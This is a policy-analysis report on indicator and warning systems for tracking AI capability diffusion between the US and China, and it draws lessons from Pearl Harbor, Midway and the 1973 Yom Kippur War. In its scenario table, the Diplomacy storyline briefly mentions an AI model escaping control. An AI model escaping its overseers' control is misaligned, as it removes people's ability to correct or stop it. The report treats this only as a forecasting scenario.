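# Indicator and warning systems for shifts in AI capability diffusion

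## What an indicator system for AI diffusion must tell apart

An indicator and warning system is a list of observable signs, chosen in advance, that helps a decision-maker judge which of several possible futures is arriving. US intelligence agencies began drawing up such lists in about 1948 to detect Soviet preparations for war. Cold War analysts followed troop movements and call-ups of reservists, while an analyst applying the method to artificial intelligence (AI) follows test scores, chip deliveries, published software and new laws. The possible futures differ in who is ahead in AI and who else can obtain the same abilities.

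In December 2026 US companies hold the strongest models. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail by a number of months that depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a gap of four months for general ability (May 2026), six to seven for cyber skills (October) and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs (September). The choice of figure matters because an official who believes the lead will hold has reason to guard it, while one who expects everybody to have today's abilities within a year would do better to spend money on defences instead.

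### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from the first developer that has it to other developers, states and users. The lag is the number of months between a leading model reaching some level of capability and a follower reaching it. (Some forecasters use "diffusion" for the speed at which businesses put a technology to work, which is a different matter: a country can adopt AI everywhere and be unable to build any of it.)

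An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's service, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can let a follower shorten its lag without repeating all of the leader's research.

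The safest test for comparing models is a held-out benchmark, whose questions developers have not seen and cannot train on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, notes that models often reach near-ceiling scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. It adds that researchers have found questions from many widely used tests in training data.

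Much of the warning vocabulary used here comes from *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which Cynthia Grabo first wrote as a classified text in the early 1970s while working on strategic warning for the US government. Grabo distinguishes indicators from indications. For her, an indicator is a step that an adversary should or may take before a war, listed while it is still only expected. An indication is information that the adversary is actually taking the step. "A leading Chinese developer stops publishing its parameters" is an indicator today and would become an indication if it happened. No single planner decides on AI diffusion the way a general staff decides on an attack, so the definition used here is broader. An indicator is any event or measurement, named in advance, that an observer would expect if a given future were arriving. It can be an absence, such as a release that fails to appear.

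A warning is a judgement that a given future is becoming likely, passed to a decision-maker in time to act on it. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, as Grabo illustrates with Korea in 1950. US and allied forces met Chinese troops there from about 26 October. On 15 November the interagency committee responsible for such assessments issued what she considers a substantial warning of major Chinese intervention. Nobody ordered a halt to the advance towards the Yalu river, and on 26 November the Chinese launched their massive offensive. The episode counts as a great intelligence failure even though both the information and the judgement existed.

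The base rate of an event is how often it happens, before considering any indicator. The diagnostic value of an observation is how much more probable it is under one future than under another, which the likelihood ratio expresses as a number. A false alarm is a warning of something that does not happen. A key assumption is a belief on which the reading of many indicators depends, so an error in it can make all of them misleading at once. For example, nearly everything written about the AI race assumes that the best published models are close to the best models in existence.

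Grabo also distinguished between what an adversary can do (capability) and what it means to do (intention). Field commanders had a rule that intelligence should estimate only capabilities. She thought the rule was sound for a commander but insufficient for a government, which wants to know what will happen. She added that an extraordinary build-up of force is often the best single evidence of intent, because states do not ordinarily pay for one unless they expect to use it.

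This last inference applies only partly to AI. A country that buys chips and builds data centres on a huge scale surely means to train strong models, so capability and intention lead to the same forecast of who will be ahead. But the construction doesn't show whether a developer will let the public download those models. Releasing a finished model is easy, the developer can easily change its mind before then, and the data centre looks the same from outside either way.

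### The two questions

The leadership question is whether the lag of the best follower country, at present China, is growing, steady or vanishing. The spread question is whether anyone can obtain recent frontier capability, or only the users of a controlled service. An observer settles both on 31 December 2027:

- Leadership, on held-out tests. *Widening lead*: the lag is over 12 months. *Steady lag*: it is between 4 and 12 months. *Convergence*: it is under 4 months, or the follower has overtaken the United States.
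- Spread. *Broad access*: some downloadable model matches the frontier of 12 months earlier in a dangerous domain, such as cyber attack or the design of pathogens. *Restricted access*: no downloadable model does.

These thresholds are this report's working definitions, and other groups draw the lines elsewhere or not at all. Their exact position matters less than whether the answers to each question are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. If they are, an observer can assign probabilities that add up to 100% across the three leadership answers, do the same for the two spread answers, and check at the end of 2027 how accurate both forecasts were.

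The lag runs from the date when a US model first reached the follower country's best held-out score to the date when the follower reached it. If the follower has no new results, this measure stays fixed at its last good one, so an extra rule is needed. If US models have held a clearly higher level for more than 12 months and no follower has matched it by the closing date, the lead counts as widening, however small the last measured lag was.

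The published estimates for 2026 fall within steady lag, but they compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between countries only indirectly. The four-month estimate for general ability is on the boundary with convergence, and an error of a few weeks would move it into that category. The largest estimate would have to nearly double to indicate a widening lead.

Access to advanced AI capabilities is already broad, at least for cyber skills. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, well within the 12-month line. Epoch AI had reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier performance within a year. Restricted access would therefore be a change from recent experience, and anyone who forecasts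 it should explain what will stop capabilities from spreading.

People often treat which country leads in AI and how widely the capability has spread as a single question, "the AI race", but an indicator system must tell them apart because either can change without the other. If a US laboratory publishes a model that is some months behind its own best, foreigners gain a great deal and the laboratory stays ahead. If a state steals a rival's model parameters, it closes the lag overnight and has every reason not to share them with anyone else.

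Some signs are evidence about only one question. A law against publishing large models is strong evidence about future access but almost none about which country will be ahead. A strong new Chinese open-weight model is evidence of both a short lag and broad access, though perhaps much stronger evidence of one than the other.

The questions are connected, though, because the best downloadable models are Chinese. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing, a shrinking lag brings newer capability to everyone, and a lag beyond 12 months would probably mean restricted access unless US companies published strong models themselves. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the usual comparison of open with closed models would show a growing gap, even though China might be catching up.

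### What published scenarios would lead an observer to expect

Scenario writers have described many AI futures, but they usually sort them by variables other than leadership and spread. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios with two endings each for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The study's web page, *The future of AI*, lists two main variables: whether automated research makes progress fast or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. Neither is the same as leadership or spread. For example, two secretive national projects with equal capabilities are competing actors, but nobody outside them can obtain those capabilities. The mapping below is therefore based on the events in each storyline, as they stand at the end of 2027.

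| Scenario | Leadership | Spread | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Convergence | Broad access | Funding for giant training runs dries up; a European company almost matches the leaders; firms publish older or smaller models |
| Big AI | Widening lead | Restricted access | Chinese training runs take months where US runs take weeks; investors and fear of liability push developers to close their models |
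| Diplomacy | No lag given | Unclear in 2027, restricted access from 2029 | Companies hold back their best systems; a model escapes control; the US and China ban large open models |
| Arms Race | Convergence in June 2027, after which China slips back | Restricted access | Chinese companies stop publishing parameters; prominent researchers go silent; satellites photograph huge building sites |
| Take-off | Convergence on published models | Broad access | A US company publishes a frontier-level open model and a Chinese rival answers two days later |

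Part of the set is already out of date. In Plateau, capabilities level off by late 2026, but they have kept rising. As one small example, the best score on Epoch AI's furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Plateau remains useful for its later events, especially an ending in which an American open-weight model rivals the leader's breakthrough after four months, criminals use uncensored copies, and the US, the EU and China all ban open publication of models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

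In the Arms Race storyline, China catches up with the US because its agents steal the parameters of several US models with an insider's help. The US government discovers the theft but keeps it secret, so an outside observer would see the two countries' capabilities converge without knowing why. Most of the visible signs are absences. China stops publishing parameters, both sides release little, and well-known researchers disappear from social media. An observer who counted only events, and not absences, would conclude that little was happening.

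Take-off shows how a bad key assumption can distort a measurement. Its fictional US company publishes an open model that is five months behind its internal system. Two days later, a Chinese rival releases a model that beats the open model at software engineering but trails it in general reasoning. Judged by published models, this is convergence. But if the Chinese company had nothing better in reserve, the true lag would be about five months or a little more, which is steady lag. The same facts can fall on either side of a threshold, depending on a belief about unreleased models that no outside test can check.

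Comparing the storylines also shows that some signs, even if important in themselves, do little to tell these futures apart. In both Big AI and Take-off, companies offer customers discounts in exchange for data on how they use AI agents, and in almost every storyline AI agents become routine for programmers. Access to computing power distinguishes Big AI from Take-off much better. In Big AI, export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips, while in Take-off the leading Chinese company gets five times its former computing power through an alliance with a domestic technology giant.

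RAND's work is harder to map. In the 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) into three camps, but they exclude comparisons between countries. Readers can still infer expectations about leadership from the camps.

"Scaling maximalists" think more computing power on present designs will be enough to reach AGI. If they are right, the country with the most chips should widen its lead. "Paradigm shift advocates" expect AGI to need new ideas. Because ideas spread through papers and people, a lead in chips would then be worth less and overtaking would be more plausible. "Economic skeptics" doubt that capability will change the economy quickly, and their view leaves open whether the lead will widen or another country will overtake the leader.

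The review also covers the possibility that AI speeds up AI research inside laboratories before the products reach the market. Published scores might then stay close together while the real gap grew, as in the Take-off problem.

RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) announced an earlier set of eight scenarios, which RAND arranged by how centralised AGI development is and by who gains geopolitically. Centralisation has some bearing on how capabilities spread, but geopolitical outcomes come years after the events that indicators must detect.

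### Who needs the answers, and how early

Grabo distinguishes strategic warning, which can come weeks or months ahead and does not indicate the exact date, from tactical warning, which comes when the attack is already under way. Users of an AI indicator system differ mainly in how much of each they need. The lead times below are working estimates based on what each user has to do.

Export-control officials decide which chips and chipmaking machines may go abroad. A new rule stops future deliveries but leaves installed chips running, so it takes time to affect the lag. Officials therefore need strategic warning on the leadership question at least a year ahead, and a report that convergence has already happened is nearly useless to them.

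Cyber defenders care about the spread of AI capabilities on two timescales. For planning, the current lag in cyber skills gives them roughly half a year between a closed model showing a new attacking skill and anyone being able to download a comparable model. For daily work, they have much less time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender's warning time for such attacks is the gap between publishing a fix and installing it.

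Laboratories need both answers to decide how heavily to guard their parameters, how long to test a model before release, and whether to publish it for download, which they cannot undo. Three to six months of warning would let a laboratory repeat its tests for dangerous skills and strengthen its safeguards before deciding. Tightening security against a foreign intelligence service probably takes longer.

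None of these users should infer from an indication how soon an event will follow. Early indicator lists sorted preparations for war into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but Grabo reports that most lists later dropped the division because it misled people. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May, more than three months earlier. Grabo also cautions that even a major crisis produces only a small fraction of the listed events, that collectors see only a fraction of those, and that ticking off items has never by itself produced a warning.

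The pace of AI adds a difficulty she did not face. Four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025, and Sarma and colleagues conclude that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want triggers for reassessment set in advance and tied to observable events, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own.

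Some evidence suggests that people looking at the same events disagree about how much time is left to act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after the development of an "AGI". Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on how each of them defined the technology. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. Agreeing on a threshold and a date beforehand would at least avoid a dispute over definitions during a crisis.

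## Pearl Harbor and the problem of irrelevant signals

Grabo lists the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor as one reason US agencies took up strategic warning after the Second World War. On the morning of 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers struck the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 Americans. By then the United States had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages for more than a year.

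Historians still argue about why that did not help, and the answer matters for designing indicators. If officials had the relevant information but missed it among irrelevant signals, a shorter, more specific list of indicators might have helped them notice it. If they never had it, they needed to collect different information. If they had it but would not act, a list would have done little good on its own.

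### What officials could see

Army codebreakers solved the Japanese cipher machine they called PURPLE in September 1940. By late 1941 the Army and Navy together were translating 50 to 75 intercepts a day, according to David Kahn's *Why Weren't We Warned?* (1991). Officers carried the most important ones, under the cover name MAGIC, in locked briefcases to a handful of readers: the president, three cabinet secretaries, the heads of the Army and Navy, their war planners and some intelligence officers. Then they took the papers back and burned them. The list of readers did not include Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, or General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii and was responsible for protecting the fleet in harbour.

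Japan's main naval code was much harder to break. Kahn estimates that US codebreakers could understand only 10 to 15 per cent of each message in December 1941. So analysts tracked the warships using call signs, the volume of radio traffic and the compass bearing of each transmitter.

A joint committee of Congress established who had known what and published its findings as *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946). A month later the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, studied the intelligence side of that report in *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), which supplies most of the chronology below.

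| Date (1941) | Sign | Who had it before the attack | What else it fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Tokyo asks its Honolulu consulate to report ships by zone of the harbour (the "bomb plot" message) | Intelligence officers and planners in Washington, but nobody in Hawaii | Thorough spying; a wish for shorter telegrams |
| 15 November, translated 3 December | Tokyo wants reports on ships in harbour twice a week, at irregular times | Washington only | A watch on whether the fleet sails west to defend the Philippines |
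| Late November | Carriers drop out of radio traffic; by 2 December there is no reliable information on four of them | Kimmel and the radio analysts | Carriers waiting in home waters while other ships attack in South-East Asia |
| 27 November | The Navy Department sends a "war warning" | Kimmel; Short receives a separate Army warning | An attack on the Philippines, the Thai or Malay peninsula or Borneo, which the Navy message lists; sabotage in Hawaii |
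| 1 December | Japanese warships change call signs after one month instead of six | Kimmel | Secrecy before a move south |
| 3–6 December | Japanese diplomats destroy their codes | Washington; Kimmel, four times; Short possibly, by an indirect route | War with Britain and the US, anywhere |
| 6 December | In a tapped telephone call, someone in Japan asks a Honolulu resident named Mori about aircraft, searchlights and ships | The FBI, Short and naval intelligence in Hawaii, but not Kimmel | Ordinary espionage; preparation for sabotage |
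| 6–7 December | Japan sends a fourteen-part reply to US proposals, with orders to deliver it at 1 p.m. Washington time | A few officials in Washington | A break in relations; an attack somewhere at that hour |
| 7 December, before 7 a.m. | A US destroyer attacks a submarine near the harbour entrance | The Navy in Hawaii | A false contact; a lone scout |
| 7 December, about 7 a.m. | Radar detects aircraft more than 130 miles from Oahu | An Army radar crew and a duty officer | American bombers due from California |

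Several of these items got within one step of the person who could have used them and went no further. Kimmel did not tell Short that Japanese diplomats were burning codes, because he did not think it was vitally important. Short testified that nothing else would have affected him more, although one of his own intelligence officers had heard the news from Navy sources by about 3 December and may have passed it on. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, and his chief war planner both believed that Kimmel was receiving MAGIC, but neither checked during more than six months of growing tension.

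Each commander in Hawaii also relied on precautions that the other was not taking. Short assumed that Navy aircraft were patrolling far out to sea, while Kimmel assumed that the Army had its radar, guns and fighters on alert. Short took the Army's warning of 27 November mainly as a reason to prevent sabotage. His men therefore parked aircraft close together where sentries could watch them, which made the planes easy targets from the air.

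Washington's last chance to warn Hawaii came on the Sunday morning. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, saw the order for delivery at one o'clock Washington time, which was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii, and at once drafted a message to the Pacific commands. The officer responsible for sending it could not reach Hawaii on the Army's radio and did not tell Marshall. The message went by commercial telegraph and arrived after the attack.

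### Wohlstetter: signals and noise

*Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (Roberta Wohlstetter, 1962) gives the best-known explanation of why the attack came as a surprise. Wohlstetter uses "signal" for evidence of what an adversary is about to do, and "noise" for misleading or irrelevant evidence. She argued that the signals were present in 1941 and that officials missed them "because of a plethora of irrelevant ones". Signals are easy to pick out after the event, when everyone knows what they pointed to.

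She did not claim that any one person could have seen the whole pattern. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* highlights her evidence that no person or agency ever had all the signals at one time, and that none of the last estimates before the attack included Pearl Harbor among the targets. Those who read MAGIC saw each message briefly, had no chance to study the series, and assumed that the other readers were drawing the same conclusions. News from the war in Europe competed for their attention, and they had already been through three alerts that year, on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October.

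According to Kahn's figures on the consulates' spying, US codebreakers intercepted 59 messages about ship movements in the Philippines and 20 about Hawaii between 1 August and 6 December, besides others about Panama, San Diego, San Francisco and Seattle. An analyst who ranked targets by the number of Japanese questions would have put Manila far ahead. But the bomb plot message was a different kind of question, since it asked for the harbour to be divided into zones. The useful comparison would have been how many other ports Tokyo wanted divided this way, which Kahn's totals do not show.

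"Noise" is also a poor description of the South-East Asian evidence. Japan attacked the Philippines and Malaya on the first day of the war, and Borneo about a week later, so the Navy's warning was correct about every region it named. Officials erred by treating good evidence for a southern offensive as evidence against a raid on Hawaii, although Japan could do both and did. They needed to distinguish an attack on the south alone from an attack on both the south and Hawaii, but burned codes, troop convoys and a diplomatic ultimatum were almost equally likely in either case.

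In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), Wohlstetter compared the 1941 attack with the missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. Expectations had misled the US government again. A Hoover Institution essay on the four US intelligence estimates written before the crisis finds that analysts were gravely worried about communism spreading in Latin America but not especially worried about a military threat from Cuba. But in mid-October a spy plane photographed the launch sites while Soviet crews were still building them, and President Kennedy had days to choose a response. The photographs had hardly any other plausible explanation. No evidence in 1941 was that clear until the radar contact, less than an hour before the attack. Wohlstetter concluded from the comparison that warning cannot be studied apart from the decision it is meant to serve. The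 comparison also gives her critics some support, because the Americans were rescued in 1962 by new evidence, after better sorting of the old reports had not been enough.

### Kahn: the missing information

Kahn rejects the noise theory. "There were no true signals," he writes. Codebreakers could not have found the plan because Japan never told its ambassadors about it and never sent the strike force a radio message that mentioned Pearl Harbor.

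*Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008) describes how the fleet kept that secrecy at sea. Before the carriers left, crews disabled their transmitters, often by sliding paper between the contacts of the Morse keys. One battleship's communications officer put the key in a box and slept on it. Tokyo sent orders by one-way broadcast, which the ships could receive without answering. Some of the fleet's regular radio operators stayed ashore and sent meaningless messages under the carriers' old call signs. American listeners recognized individual operators by their touch on the key, so they assumed the operators were aboard.

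The trick produced false locations. On 22 November a US station in the Philippines took a bearing on what it believed to be the carrier *Akagi* and placed the ship at Sasebo, in south-western Japan. The *Akagi* was in the Kurile Islands, far to the north-east, preparing to sail for Hawaii. A single bearing gives a direction but not a distance, and the Americans had almost no other source to check it against. Analysts also expected Japan to follow its doctrine. For decades Japanese exercises had kept the main fleet at home to await an American advance, and analysts interpreted the silence to fit that pattern. Israeli analysts would similarly interpret Egyptian preparations in 1973 to fit an assumption they trusted.

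But the US Navy did collect a great deal of relevant material, which weakens Kahn's case. *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a volume in the official *United States Cryptologic History*, counts 26,581 Japanese naval messages that American stations intercepted between early September and 4 December 1941 but could not read at the time. When codebreakers returned to the surviving messages in 1945 and 1946, they found evidence that carriers had been practising with specially modified torpedoes, and orders to fire them at anchored battleships in a Japanese bay. Three carriers were to take extra fuel oil as deck cargo, and the force was rehearsing refuelling under way.

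None of these messages named Pearl Harbor, but unlike the burned codes, they helped narrow down the target. A force bound for the Philippines or Malaya had Japanese bases within reach and little need to refuel in mid-ocean. Few targets fit a plan to torpedo anchored battleships far beyond ordinary supply, and Pearl Harbor would have been among the most likely. Kahn dismisses this kind of argument as hindsight, and he is right that the messages would not have settled the matter.

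*A New View of Pearl Harbor* attributes the failure to read the naval intercepts more to a shortage of codebreakers than to Japanese silence or deception. Much of the Navy's skilled staff was working on diplomatic messages, which could be read within hours. Senior officials had come to depend on these messages, but they contained nothing about the movements of the fleet. The naval intercepts were sent to Washington by post and sat unread. This seems a better account than Kahn's. The Americans put their effort into the source that was yielding results, but those results could not show where the carriers were going.

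### Dahl: general and specific warning

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compares intelligence failures with successes. He argues that imagination and better analysis matter less than people think, and that attacks fail when intelligence officers obtain precise, tactical information and decision-makers are willing to listen to it.

The evidence from Hawaii in 1941 supports him against the congressional committee, which thought imagination had been lacking. The idea of an air raid was familiar. It had been a standard scenario in the fleet's annual exercises since 1928, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts, and in August 1941 a Honolulu newspaper ran a headline about Short and the danger of one. Kimmel wrote in February that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible. In March the two officers responsible for air defence there described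 a fast raiding force that might arrive without any warning from US intelligence. These warnings were correct, but none gave a date, and a commander cannot keep every crew and aircraft at full readiness indefinitely for an attack that may never come.

Six months later, at Midway, the US Navy did much better. Commander Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers in Hawaii could still read only a small part of the Japanese naval code, as Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) notes. But by spring 1942 they could tell that Japan was planning a large operation against a place it called "AF", which they believed was the US base on Midway atoll. To test this, the garrison at Midway reported by uncoded radio that its water plant had failed, and the Japanese soon reported that AF was short of water.

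This was an unusually good indicator because the Americans worked out what they would hear if their guess was right, and arranged things so that hardly anything else could produce the same result.

Codebreakers in Washington still disagreed with Rochefort, so Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, had to choose between two teams. Safford (2020), in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway*, records the argument in Rochefort's favour. If the fleet prepared for 3 June and nothing happened, it might look silly, but the ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If it did not prepare and the Japanese came, the Navy would have a second Pearl Harbor and no excuse. Nimitz recalled a task force from the South Pacific, which refuelled and sailed for Midway on 28 May. Repairs to the damaged carrier *Yorktown* ended on the 30th, and the two groups met at sea on 2 June. In the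 battle that followed, American aircraft sank four of the carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor. (Laurance Safford was no neutral witness. He had founded the Navy's codebreaking unit and wrote as Rochefort's defender, and Kahn reports that almost nobody has accepted his claim that officials suppressed a crucial intercept in December 1941.)

It is hard to say which half of Dahl's theory the contrast supports. Two reviews in Strategic Studies Quarterly even summarise his view of Pearl Harbor differently. According to one, he concludes that the information was available, analysed and presented in both cases, and that the main difference was the commanders who received it. According to the other, he blames a lack of tactical intelligence as well as a poor response. The chronology fits the second version better, since Kimmel never received anything as specific as "AF".

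Between December and June, the intelligence also became more precise, the commander was new, the country was at war, and everyone involved remembered Pearl Harbor. Any of these changes could have made Nimitz more willing to act. The second reviewer, in a passage hosted by Air University Press, also objects that Dahl does not explain what US leaders could have done to prevent the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, however willing they were to listen. Being receptive to a warning makes little difference if an official has no useful way to respond.

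### What one case can show

The chronology in the table was compiled with hindsight. It includes the signs that investigators looked for once they knew the target was Pearl Harbor, and it leaves out the dozens of messages about Manila and Panama that arrived in the same briefcases. The congressional committee was aware of this problem. It accepted that no senior officer in Washington had seen in the berthing messages the meaning that later seemed obvious. It still held Kimmel and Short responsible, although it was unsure what they would have done with all the information they said they had been denied.

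Pearl Harbor is also famous because it was a failure. When a warning works, the enemy may call off the attack, and the episode is then recorded as a false alarm or not recorded at all. A historian who studies only disasters will find ignored warnings in every one, but will learn little about how many warnings officials ignored without harm. Dahl improves on this by including successes, though he too had to choose from cases that left a record.

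Judging any of the signs requires knowing how often it had appeared without an attack following. Partial counts exist for a few of them. The carriers had disappeared from radio traffic twice before in 1941, in February and July. Each time analysts assumed they were being held near Japan, and Kahn says later evidence proved the analysts right. By that record, Kimmel's guess in December was reasonable, though Hanyok's account casts some doubt on the July precedent. He says two carriers sailed south towards Formosa that month under radio silence, until one of them broke it. The three earlier alerts had also passed without an attack. No such count exists for the burning of codes. Nearly all the witnesses called it the most significant news of the final days, and they agreed after the attack that it had meant war.

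A single case can still disprove a general claim. Pearl Harbor shows that a government can be taken by surprise even while reading an adversary's most secret diplomatic traffic. It also shows in detail how a message can fail to reach the person who needs it. But one case cannot establish how common either problem is, or which remedy would prevent the most surprises.

### Choosing indicators that survive the dispute

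Wohlstetter, Kahn and Dahl would spend a warning budget differently, but a few rules hold up whichever of them is right.

An indicator should be something we would expect to see in one possible future but not in the others. Choosing indicators this way reduces noise, if noise was the problem at Pearl Harbor, and tells collectors what to look for, if the problem was missing information. In 1941, Japanese practice at refuelling in mid-ocean would have met this standard, unlike diplomatic tension. In AI, if a leading Chinese developer kept selling access to its best model but stopped publishing the parameters, that would be evidence for a future of restricted access over one of broad access. Another rise in the developer's test scores would be consistent with both.

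Every indicator also needs a named person who checks it, reports the result and knows who must receive it. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling included among the causes of surprise the dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Kimmel and Short made this assumption at Pearl Harbor. For AI diffusion, one analyst might check each month whether the strongest Chinese model is available for download, and tell a particular official when an expected release has not appeared.

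Analysts should put part of their effort into the future they think unlikely. Grabo lists thin collection against improbable but very dangerous threats as a recurring problem, and the unread naval messages of 1941 are a clear example. An observer who expects a steady lag should still pay for held-out tests of Chinese models that are sold only as a service, since convergence might appear there first.

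## The Yom Kippur War and the problem of a trusted assumption

At about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Unlike the Americans before Pearl Harbor, Israeli intelligence officers knew where the enemy's forces were, roughly how large they were and which way they faced. But they interpreted this information using a belief about what Egypt needed before it would fight, and that belief was about a year out of date.

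Surprise was especially dangerous for Israel because most of its soldiers were reservists, who needed time to reach their units. Until they arrived, a small regular force had to hold the borders. On the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones, according to the Center for Israel Education (2014). Israel won the war after 19 days, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

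### The Concept

Israelis call the mistaken belief "the Concept". The Agranat Commission (1974), a state inquiry led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, described its two parts. The first was that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, and in particular to paralyse the Israeli air force by attacking its main airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2014), Egypt was also waiting for Scud missiles to deter Israeli strikes deep inside Egypt.

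The Concept was reasonable at first. In 1967 Israeli aircraft had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and Egypt's leaders did not think they could retake the Sinai peninsula until they could counter Israel's air force. Israel knew this from excellent sources, among them Ashraf Marwan, a close adviser to President Anwar Sadat who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Analysts who relied on the Concept correctly forecast several times that there would be no war. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends it as the kind of flexible working assumption that everyone has to make. That defense seems fair for the years up to 1972.

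In autumn 1972 Sadat decided to fight with the weapons he had. He planned a limited war in which his army would cross the Suez Canal and seize a strip of Sinai, and the shock would start negotiations over the rest. Ground-based anti-aircraft missiles would keep Israeli aircraft away from his troops, so he did not need bombers that could reach Israeli airfields. The Concept still described what Egypt would need to reconquer the whole peninsula, but Sadat was no longer planning to do that by force.

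Participants disagree about whether Israel had evidence of the change. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad, said he had passed on information about the new strategy. Eli Zeira, who became head of military intelligence (known by its Hebrew acronym, Aman) that October, denied it. But Ezer Weizman, a former air force commander, had seen the weak point without any secret source. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) notes that he had argued that Egypt could go to war whenever it liked unless Israel destroyed Egypt's missile sites.

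Egypt also came closer to meeting the old condition. Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in April 1973, and the Soviet Union supplied a brigade of Scuds in August. The commission's wording of the Concept refers only to "sufficient" air power and gives no number of aircraft, so an analyst could always say that Egypt did not yet have enough.

### How analysts explained the build-up

Israel received warnings from several sources in September. Sadat and Syrian president Hafez al-Assad met King Hussein of Jordan in Cairo between the 10th and the 12th, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. On the 25th, Hussein flew secretly to Israel to see Prime Minister Golda Meir. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), an essay from The Times of Israel, says Hussein warned her of a joint Egyptian and Syrian attack, though historians dispute how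 explicit he was. Foreign intelligence sources had already given Israel eleven other warnings of war that month.

General Yitzhak Hofi, who commanded the northern front, told the general staff on 24 September that he might get too little warning of a Syrian attack. Two days later the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, visited the Golan, and the army sent some more tanks and guns. But Aman considered the Syrian deployment a precaution against an Israeli strike. The second half of the Concept, that Syria would not fight without Egypt, removed any remaining doubt.

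Egypt announced an exercise along the canal for 1–7 October, and every night large convoys arrived behind the sand ramparts on the Egyptian side. Egypt had held similar exercises before, so analysts assumed that the buildup was for another one. The commission later pointed out that the size of the forces on the front lines, and the direction they faced, had no precedent. Egyptian soldiers also had permission to break the Ramadan fast, which would have been unusual for a routine exercise.

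Meir held a consultation about the borders on 3 October. *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974), which reprints the commission's partial report, quotes the assessment that Brigadier-General Arye Shalev, head of research at Aman, gave there. He thought war unlikely because the Egyptians and Syrians had not changed their own assessment of the balance of forces in Sinai. Nobody present disagreed. Meir put the subject on the agenda for the cabinet meeting of Sunday 7 October, but the war began the day before.

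Shalev's argument depended on what Arab leaders believed about Sinai, so no number of Syrian tanks on the Golan could have changed his conclusion. Under the Concept, analysts discounted evidence about Syria because Egypt was not ready, and discounted evidence about Egypt because it lacked the aircraft. Both judgments depended on the condition that Egypt would not attack without the aircraft, which Sadat had already abandoned.

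On the night of 4–5 October, Aman intercepted news that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. An Egyptian exercise did not account for this, and Zeira later testified that it had troubled him because he had no clear explanation. The commission found that Aman's confidence began to weaken that Friday morning, but Aman still rated the probability of war "low", and even "lower than low". That day it also distributed a review listing many signs that both armies were ready to attack. Five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria now thought war highly likely or certain, but the political and military leaders who received its estimate did not know this.

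That night Marwan met Zamir in London and told him that the attack would come the next day. At about 4.30 a.m. Zeira notified the army that war would begin at 6 p.m. on both fronts. At 9.25 a.m. Meir approved full mobilisation of the reserves, but she refused, for political reasons, to strike first. The war began at about 2 p.m., when units on the canal were still out of position. Zeira later accused Marwan of being a double agent, a claim most intelligence officers reject.

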